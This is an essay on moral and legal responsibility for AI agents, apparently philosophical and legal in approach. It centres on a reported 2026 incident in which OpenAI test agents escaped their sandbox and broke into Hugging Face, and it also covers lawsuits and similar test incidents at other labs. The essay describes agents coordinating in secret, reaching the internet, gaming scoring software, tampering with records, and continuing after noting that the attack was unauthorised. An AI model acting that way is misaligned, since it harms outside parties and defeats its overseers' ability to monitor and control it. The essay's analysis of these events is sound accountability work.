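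Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders define agency without reference to mental states in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). In their account, an agent responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is morally good if all its actions respect a certain threshold and evil if any of them violates it. They compare such agents to dogs. A search-and-rescue dog can save a life, and we can correct a dog that damages property, but we do not hold dogs morally responsible. Similarly, people can modify or delete a harmful program without first finding a human culprit.

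Floridi and Sanders call this holding the program accountable, but it is not accountability in Bovens's sense, because nobody asks the program to explain itself. It is more like recalling a car with faulty brakes. The clinic should switch off its agent before anyone works out who was at fault, but it doesn't need to call the agent a moral agent to do that.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* replies to Floridi and Sanders by separating the user's view from the designer's. A user may think that an agent changes its own rules when the designer can see that it follows a fixed table. The paper holds the designer of such an agent fully responsible for its behaviour. Many language models are also fixed in this sense, although their designers cannot read them as they could read a table.

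### The comparison with companies

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) makes the most developed case that machines could be held responsible. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List thinks the company itself should have been blamed, in addition to anyone who worked there.

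List sets three conditions for being fit to be held responsible: the knowledge condition, the control condition, and the ability to make moral judgements about one's choices and respond to those judgements. A well-run company can meet them through its procedures, such as an ethics committee that can stop a project. List sees no reason in principle why an electronic system could not meet them too.

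In 2021 List thought that existing systems fell well short of his condition. Current language models probably come closer, because they discuss moral reasons fluently. But the condition also requires a system to act on those reasons, and one that gives good reasons when asked may not act on them during a task.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) reject the comparison with companies in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* A company, unlike an AI system, consists of people. Its managers understand criticism and may be ashamed of what they did, and a fine costs its owners money. List answers that an entity's ability to respond to reasons counts wherever it comes from. This answer works better for understanding criticism than for sanctions, since an AI system has no owners or managers inside it who would feel a fine.

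List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they are fit to be held responsible or if a legal representative takes over responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that an agreement to transfer responsibility fills a responsibility gap only if there is already a good reason to hold the accepting group responsible. I think this is right about blame, because a clinic that signs a contract to pay for a developer's mistakes does not become guilty of them by signing.

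### Consciousness and suffering

List argues that consciousness matters for whether we owe a system moral concern, but not for whether it can be responsible. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* takes the opposite view, that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. Carissa Véliz calls machines that behave morally without feeling anything "moral zombies". Sparrow links punishment to suffering.

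They partly disagree about what blame is for. If it is meant to improve the target's behavior, a system that understood the criticism and changed its conduct would be a suitable target, whether or not it felt anything. If it is meant to make wrongdoers suffer as they deserve, a system that cannot suffer is the wrong target. Deleting the clinic's agent would protect other children without making anyone suffer.

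| Requirement | Could a more general system meet it without consciousness? |
|---|---|
| Understanding moral reasons | Probably, if the test is what it can explain and apply |
| Acting on those reasons | Probably, though it would have to do so reliably in new situations |
| Knowledge and control | Yes, within the limits that people set |
| An intention of its own | Disputed: List's account allows it, Johnson's does not |
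| Changing in response to criticism | Yes |
| Feeling guilt or suffering punishment | No |

Greater generality should therefore help a system meet most of the requirements, but no amount of skill at other tasks would show that it can suffer. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* holds that a responsible being must be able to feel the effect of blame in some way, and that current AI cannot, but it does not rule out that future systems could. It describes a thought experiment in which a scientist replaces a person's neurons one at a time with microchips that do exactly the same work. If the person still felt pain at the end, being made of silicon would not prevent a system from feeling pain. The example shows that a silicon system feeling pain is a coherent idea, but it assumes that the chips preserve sensation, which a sceptic would deny.

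Even a conscious system might be hard to blame because it is unclear what counts as the system. The agent that ordered the syrup may have run for two minutes while thousands of copies of the same model ran elsewhere. Punishing all of them for one order seems unfair, and punishing only the copy that placed it is pointless if that copy has already stopped running. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that the swarm-like nature of the most advanced systems would make them unsuitable for personhood even if they were conscious. They also think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture.

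### Electronic persons

The law can make something a person without settling any of this. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two main theories of legal personhood. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything with legal rights or duties, and existing examples include companies, ships and municipalities. On the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of particular rights and duties, such as the right to own property or liability for damage, so the law can give an entity some of these without the rest.

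In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution asking the European Commission to consider, among other options, a special legal status for robots. Under it, the most sophisticated robots could in the long run become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The Commission never proposed such a status, and in 2020 Parliament recommended against giving AI systems legal personality.

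The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected in 2017 that people would use electronic persons to escape liability. Suppose the developer registers the clinic's agent as an electronic person and puts $5,000 in its account. If the agent is the only party liable for the child's $40,000 treatment, the family is left $35,000 short, and neither the developer nor the clinic owes the difference. Someone could also empty the account before the family sues. A human debtor with no money can still apologise or, for a serious wrong, go to prison.

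Bryson and colleagues support the objection with the case of the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to stabilise the price of tin. It ran up large debts and became insolvent when the price collapsed in 1985. Its creditors sued the member governments, but the English courts held that the debts belonged to the Council alone. Courts can hold a legal person's owners liable, but they do so rarely and unpredictably, and an autonomous system might not even have an owner.

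List is right that legal personhood need not relieve anyone of responsibility, because directors and managers can still be responsible when their company is a legal person. A legislature could keep developers and deployers fully liable and require every electronic person to carry enough insurance. But the insurer would then pay claimants, and the law could achieve the same result by making the deployer or developer buy the policy. Unless the system has property and interests of its own, electronic personhood is therefore close to redundant, and it is dangerous if it lets developers and deployers escape liability.

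### Rights without consciousness, and duties without rights

In 2024 the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued that advanced AI systems with goals of their own should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for certain wrongs. Their main reason is human safety, and their argument does not require the systems to be conscious.

They start from a conflict in which humans can switch off an AI with different goals, and the AI may be able to harm humans first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other is peaceful and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1, although peace would have given each of them 3.

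Now suppose both sides can trade under contracts that courts enforce, and that years of trade would be worth another 4 to each. Lasting peace is now worth 7, more than the 5 from a surprise attack. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, which gets it 1 instead of 0. Contract rights therefore make peace a stable outcome but don't guarantee it.

An AI that owned property would also have something to lose in court, which answers part of the objection from Bryson and colleagues. But the proposal relies on the AI continuing to need human trading partners. A system that could soon do everything for itself would gain little from trade, and its accumulated wealth could make it harder to control. Hoel and Aguirre list loss of control among the dangers of legal personhood for AI and recommend keeping natural persons in charge. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute,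 the group behind the two model liability bills. The proposal also has little relevance to an ordering agent that runs for two minutes and has no use for money.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues took almost the opposite approach in 2025, proposing "law-following AI". The law would impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights or making them legal persons, and developers would design agents to refuse instructions that break important laws. The aim is to prevent "AI henchmen", their term for agents that serve their users loyally but have no regard for the law. Governments could require agents to be designed this way before anyone uses them in sensitive roles.

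In the Australian fitness-class case, a law-following agent would have told its user that the class was full instead of breaking into the booking system. Because the agent is designed to obey the law, the proposal doesn't rely on the threat of punishment and so avoids the problem of how to punish a machine. But someone must still decide how laws about intentions apply to software. A court could consider what the agent was evidently trying to achieve, or whether its conduct would have been reasonable for a person.

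Law-following AI would do less for the child, because ordering a legal medicine in an unsuitable strength might not break any law that the agent could have recognised. And if an agent fails in its duty, somebody else still has to pay. The approach is better understood as a safety requirement for developers and deployers than as a way of holding machines responsible for harm.

### State laws against AI personhood

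Some American states have ruled out AI personhood before anyone has seriously tried to grant it. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills to do this since 2022, and four where the bills have passed. Supporters often present them as common sense. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill said an AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

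| State | What the law or bill does | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Bars personhood for AI, animals, nature and objects | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Gives a general definition of "person" | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from terms such as "human being" and "natural person" | Became law in spring 2026 |
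| Oklahoma | Bars personhood for AI | House passed it 94 to 2 in March 2026 |
| Ohio | Declares AI "nonsentient" and bars legal personhood | Pending in June 2026; lapses if not passed this year |
| Kentucky | Would confirm that AI is not a person or a shield from criminal liability | Announced in September 2026 |

North Dakota hardly belongs with the others because, as Liebman explains, legislators removed the ban from its bill and passed a general definition instead. In June, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) also listed bills as pending in South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. The list may be out of date, since it included Tennessee, whose governor had already signed the bill according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026).

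A legislature can repeal its own law, so The Regulatory Review overstates the problem when it objects that these laws close the question permanently. Ohio's bill has a more basic flaw, which is that it declares AI "nonsentient". A legislature can decide whether courts treat AI as a person, but its declaration does not determine whether AI is sentient, and could discourage people from looking at later evidence.

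Laws that deny personhood to machines are partly meant to keep humans accountable, but they do not establish which human should be held responsible. If the clinic were in Idaho, the law would not treat its agent as a person, and the child's parents would still have to prove that somebody was careless.

The Kentucky proposal addresses human responsibility more directly. Its sponsor, Representative Adrielle Camuel, wants to ensure that nobody escapes criminal responsibility just because they used AI to carry out a crime (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). This fits a user who tells an agent to hack a bank, but it is less clear that the proposal would cover a user whose agent decided to hack one after an innocent request.

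### Whether a responsible machine would relieve its makers

Suppose a future agent meets every condition for blame. It knows that the strong syrup is dangerous for children and could easily ask a nurse, but orders it anyway because that finishes the task sooner. Its developer might then say that the agent alone is to blame.

List compares developers with parents, who help make their children what they are but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The comparison understates most developers' responsibility because, unlike parents, they can test thousands of versions before choosing one, sell copies of it, and correct all the copies overnight. It fits better where a developer published a model's weights years ago and strangers have since retrained it. List still holds people responsible to the extent that they operated a system, authorised its use or designed it.

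The clinic is more like an employer, who usually has to pay for a clerk's careless order even though the clerk is to blame. An employer who ignored the clerk's earlier mistakes is also to blame. The same is true if the clerk is a machine that can deserve blame.

Users who want the harm are best compared to accomplices. Someone who pays a thief to steal a painting is guilty even though the thief could have refused. The thief's guilt does not reduce the payer's, because blame is not a fixed amount that people have to share.

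Compensation, however, is a fixed amount. If the family needs $40,000 and the agent can pay $10,000, the developer and the clinic have to pay only the remaining $30,000. A responsible agent could reduce what its makers owe in this way, but only if it had its own money and the law let them deduct what it paid. Whether the agent deserved blame would not change the amount they owe.

Blaming an AI system would not change whether its developer is also to blame. A developer that took every reasonable precaution already has a good excuse, but one that ignored its own test results would have no such excuse even if the system were guilty.

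## Who answers for the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Much of the argument about the Hugging Face intrusion concerns which warnings OpenAI had and who saw them, because a developer that ignores its own test results has no good excuse for what follows. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report and a shorter summary on 26 August 2026. An outside investigation published the same day studied the agents' behavior, mostly between 7 and 13 July, but did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation.

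### The test and the break-in

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI left out some of the safeguards it puts on the models its customers use, because refusals would have kept it from measuring how well the models could hack. Two models took part in the intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The research model did most of the damage.

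The agents could install software through Artifactory, a program made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training began using it in May to leave messages for one another, and some found a way to reach the internet through it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw some of this in late May |
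| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | Responders traced an alert to the test; on-call staff advised that it could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Found the administrator-level break-in, repaired Artifactory and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | Did not connect its agents with any attack |
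| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers | Investigated an alert, found the link to Hugging Face and announced it |

Over a weekend, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The attacking agents ran without the safeguards of commercial AI models, but those safeguards hindered Hugging Face's investigation. The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and first tried to analyse them with commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used an open-weight model on its own computers.

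### Where the accounts differ

The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, states that by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report says that an alert on its systems on 19 July started the investigation. Both are partly right, because OpenAI noticed by itself that agents were misbehaving inside its network but needed Hugging Face's help to establish that they had attacked somebody else. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the attack, and it found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. By then, Hugging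 Face had also contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

The accounts also disagree about motive. The technical report describes the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had impossible tasks and had already worked out how to produce the answers without solving them. They wrongly believed the scoring software would check how they had got the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), partly agrees, saying that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct answer.

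OpenAI also changed its description of the research model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reported that OpenAI's first announcement called the model "pre-release", but the technical report says OpenAI never intended to release it.

The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary says they "should have". This small difference in wording may matter in court, because "should have" is close to an admission of fault.

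### OpenAI's leaders

Nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing on the weekend of 11 July, so nobody there controlled them. The company's leaders did control the conditions of the test, including how closely anyone watched it.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's reasoning and flags misconduct, and used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the version it uses now would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. But even a weaker monitor would have had plenty to find. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

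Measuring a model's skill at hacking required switching off its refusals, but it could have been done with the monitor on, because software that only reads a model's reasoning and alerts a person does not make the model worse at the test.

The knowledge condition is also fairly easy to meet at this level. OpenAI ran the test to find out how well its models could break into software, and it says in its technical report that cheating by models is a long-standing problem it has studied extensively. It therefore had reason to expect that a model that was good at hacking and inclined to cheat might well cheat by hacking.

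The choice of tasks made this more likely. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

*(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47*

OpenAI could have found the unsolved tasks in its own results before July. It could then have removed them or taught its models that they may stop and report that a task looks impossible, which it says it is now doing.

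The case against OpenAI is stronger than the case against any particular executive, because the company's summary does not name the people who decided where the monitors would run or who approved the restart in July.

### The research and security teams

The team that noticed forbidden internet access in late May had the first chance to stop it. Its observations did not reach the leaders who handled the 5 July alert, and OpenAI now admits weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings.

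The alert of 27 June was more specific. Responders found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network, but the on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to stop. With hindsight this looks like the worst decision in the sequence, because the staff had the right information two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It is less clear whether they had the authority to stop a run. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when to escalate a concern and who can halt or restart a test, so the old rules were probably unclear on these points. Blaming only the on-call staff would make them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

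On 5 July the security team took Artifactory offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses it knew about. OpenAI told JFrog about one of the flaws on 6 July. The repair was quick and competent, but OpenAI treated the event as a fault in Artifactory, when the agents' behaviour was at least as much of a problem. It resumed testing on 7 July without monitoring the agents' reasoning, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

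The leaders in charge of the response on 5 July did not know about the message board, which responders had found eight days earlier. Anyone who knew both that the agents were cooperating in secret and that they had just taken over a server would have had good reason to keep the tests closed. OpenAI had both pieces of information, but it seems no one person put them together in time.

### Suppliers and Hugging Face

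JFrog wrote the software the agents exploited, so it contributed to the outcome. But the flaws were previously unknown, and the agents found new ones after OpenAI reported the first. Unless evidence emerges that JFrog was careless, it does not meet the knowledge condition. OpenAI, not JFrog, also chose to rely on a program for distributing software packages as part of the barrier between its agents and the internet.

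Modal, a cloud company, has an even better excuse. The agents took over an application that one of its customers had left open to the public and used it as a base for the attack, but Modal says its own platform was not compromised. The customer and the people who had left Hugging Face login details exposed online were perhaps careless with their own security, but they could hardly have expected hundreds of agents to exploit their mistakes.

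Hugging Face had weaknesses in how it processed datasets, which it has since fixed. It also promised alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend response had been slower than it wanted. Like a landlord whose weak lock let in a burglar, Hugging Face was not to blame for the intrusion but owed its users an explanation and better protection. It disclosed the attack three days after it ended, told its users to change their access tokens and apologised for the disruption.

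Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, at first praised OpenAI's cooperation. Four days after OpenAI's announcement, he asked the company for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences and for details of the hack that others could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He was asking for repair and explanation, which a company can owe whether or not it is to blame.

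### The models

The models come closer to meeting the two conditions than a faulty brake does. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. Others refused to join, and one called it "clearly unethical". Some agents in the same test therefore recognised a reason to stop and acted on it, as List's account of responsibility requires, but many more recognised it and ignored it. During the busiest period, over 90% of the 533 active agents joined the attack.

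One refusal does not make a model reliably responsive to moral reasons, though. Some copies refused while others attacked, so it is unclear what entity, if any, could be blamed. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped running the research model and locked away its weights, a sensible precaution that affected the copies that refused as well as those that attacked.

Blaming the agents would not excuse OpenAI, which had trained them to persist and cooperate. OpenAI's own review found that its training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating and for probing off-limits systems.

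### A responsibility gap or a failure to act

OpenAI's best defence is that it had tested the sandbox and that something very unusual defeated its precautions. The agents escaped through flaws unknown even to the software's maker, and the technical report cites a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". This might be enough under Matthias's demanding standard for responsibility, since nobody at OpenAI predicted an attack on Hugging Face or could steer the agents once it began.

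That defence would be much stronger if the escape in July had been the first. By 5 July OpenAI knew that its agents had found one unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to take over the server. That was enough to expect that there might be another, even without knowing what it would be. If blame requires only foreseeing the kind of harm in enough detail to suggest a precaution, OpenAI met the knowledge condition by that date. Keeping the tests closed for longer and watching the agents when they resumed were both obvious precautions.

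Even earlier signs came in May, when agents in training used login details exposed online to search for a file on Hugging Face and to create a repository there. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this with the July attack, and its staff may have discovered it only after the attack. Still, the company later reconstructed these events, so the information was available to anyone who looked.

This seems to me a failure to act on known signs rather than a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. For individuals, it is closer to the problem of many hands, because one team saw the forbidden internet access, another traced the message board, and a third repaired the server. Bovens's suggestion to treat the organisation as a single actor works well here, because OpenAI as a whole had the knowledge and the power to stop.

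New evidence could still change this judgement. Wijk and colleagues saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI, but they spent only six days at the company and agreed that it could redact non-public information. They also did not set out to check OpenAI's account. Emails from late June might show that somebody overruled on-call staff who asked to stop the test, or that the staff had a good reason to let it run.

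### Why the hacking law is a poor fit

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Some of its offences cover damage caused recklessly or even without fault, but the access must still be intentional. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, described this requirement in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*: "it's that you knowingly hack a website".

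The thoughts that look like intent came from the agents, not from anyone the law can punish. If an employee had written "arguably unauthorized" and then continued, a prosecutor would have strong evidence of intent. One agent stopped because of similar doubts, then continued after another agent posted "GO". It treated this as authorisation, although no person had authorised anything. OpenAI's employees may have been careless, but there is no evidence that any of them wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face.

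A company normally commits a crime through its employees, and software is not an employee. In 1987 a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what a bank's employees knew separately and attribute all of it to the bank. A prosecutor could use that idea against OpenAI, where knowledge was scattered across the company. But knowing that agents might escape again looks more like recklessness than an intent to have them break into another company, and recklessness is not enough to make the access itself a crime.

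The headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) sums up an August ruling by another federal appeals court: an AI agent can't violate hacking law, "But You Might". The ruling helps when a user sends an agent somewhere it has no right to go, but much less when nobody sent it. By mid-October prosecutors had filed no criminal charges over the intrusion, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that Congress may need to act. The Hawley–Murphy bill would set a test based on what a developer should have known.

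If the law did not require intent, someone whose infected laptop attacked a bank without their knowledge could go to prison. I would therefore keep the requirement for serious crimes and deal with careless testing through a separate offence or through civil law, which the lawsuits rely on.

### The lawsuits

On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's hacking law. That law applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer "to be accessed". The second part fits OpenAI better than the federal wording does, because a company can cause its agents to access a computer without accessing it itself.

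LASST also relies on a California rule, in force since January 2026, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the rule, which covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. Even if OpenAI can't use that defense, LASST still has to show that the company acted knowingly, and OpenAI's records from May to July will be important evidence. The rule also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff is LASST, not Hugging Face, so OpenAI may ask what harm LASST suffered. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports that LASST wants a court order to prevent further hacking.

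California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, roughly a condition that endangers the community, and of misleading people about how safely it tested its models. Neither claim requires proof that anyone meant to attack Hugging Face, so the suit largely avoids the problem of intent. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its complaint.

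The state also alleges a much wider problem. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. If this is right, it is hard to keep attributing the July attack to a rare combination of events. But "lost control" could cover anything from a stray web request to a serious break-in, and the public does not have a list of the incidents.

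Bonta says OpenAI is the reason for that. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI has published far more about the July attack than companies usually do after a break-in. If the allegation is true, however, it was less open when an official asked for information, and accountability in Bovens's sense depends mostly on answering such requests.

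The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the harm, and is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation and repayment of gains. The penalties would total $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users. The order may therefore matter more than the penalties, particularly if it lets someone outside the company check how OpenAI runs its tests.

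OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major lab faces. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) gives this some support. It reports testimony to Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on instructions to restrain them. But a common practice can still be careless, and OpenAI had more warnings about its own agents than other companies did.

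### Anthropic's test incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems outside the company during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

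| | OpenAI's July intrusion | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| How the agents reached real systems | Broke through barriers using unknown flaws | Used a connection that somebody had left open by mistake |
| What the agents had reason to believe | That Hugging Face was a real company outside the test | That everything was simulated, despite evidence to the contrary |
| Attempts to hide what they did | Some agents altered records to fool the scoring software | None, according to Anthropic |
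| First public disclosure | By the victim, five days before OpenAI | From 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement |

The behaviour of Anthropic's models is easier to excuse, because they had been told that no real company was involved. Anthropic still judged it misaligned, because the models discounted signs that their environment was real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

The comparison between the companies is less favorable to Anthropic. Nobody could have told OpenAI about the unknown flaws in Artifactory, but checking whether a test computer can reach the internet is routine. A company that tells its models they may attack anything they find has a particularly strong duty to make that check. However, OpenAI resumed its tests after seeing its agents break into a server, and Anthropic's assessment describes no comparable episode.

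Both companies described their own failures in some detail, which makes it easier for others to avoid the same mistakes. But most of the information about what each company's staff knew comes from the company itself. The four cases don't include a separate incident that British government testers reported. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026).

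### What regulators and experts propose

The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, regards agents as tools and believes that audit trails show who is responsible for them. The July intrusion supports the first claim, since OpenAI was the agents' developer, deployer and user.

The second half is more doubtful. Hugging Face had an extensive record of the attack but could not tell whose agents were behind it until it compared evidence with OpenAI. The agents had also learned to tamper with records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, whereas OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These findings could both be true if they are based on different records. Even a perfect record of the agents' actions would not show who at OpenAI should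 have stopped the test. An investigator would also need staff messages and approval records.

The FTC is reportedly investigating as well. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) includes FTC rules among the possible ways to hold AI companies liable. Like California's deception claim, the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices does not require intent to hack.

The strict liability rule that Paul Ohm proposed to the Senate would not have covered the intrusion, since the reported damage was to computers and data. But his proposed right to sue over hacking by AI agents would have given Hugging Face a claim of its own.

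The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report from 4 December. The Commission had already asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority.

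That argument is stronger for OpenAI's research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, versions of which customers already use. Oddly, it would also mean that the law would apply least during testing, which is when companies mostly remove safeguards. The timing may also be a problem, because the Commission's power to fine model developers took effect on 2 August, about three weeks after the agents broke into Hugging Face.
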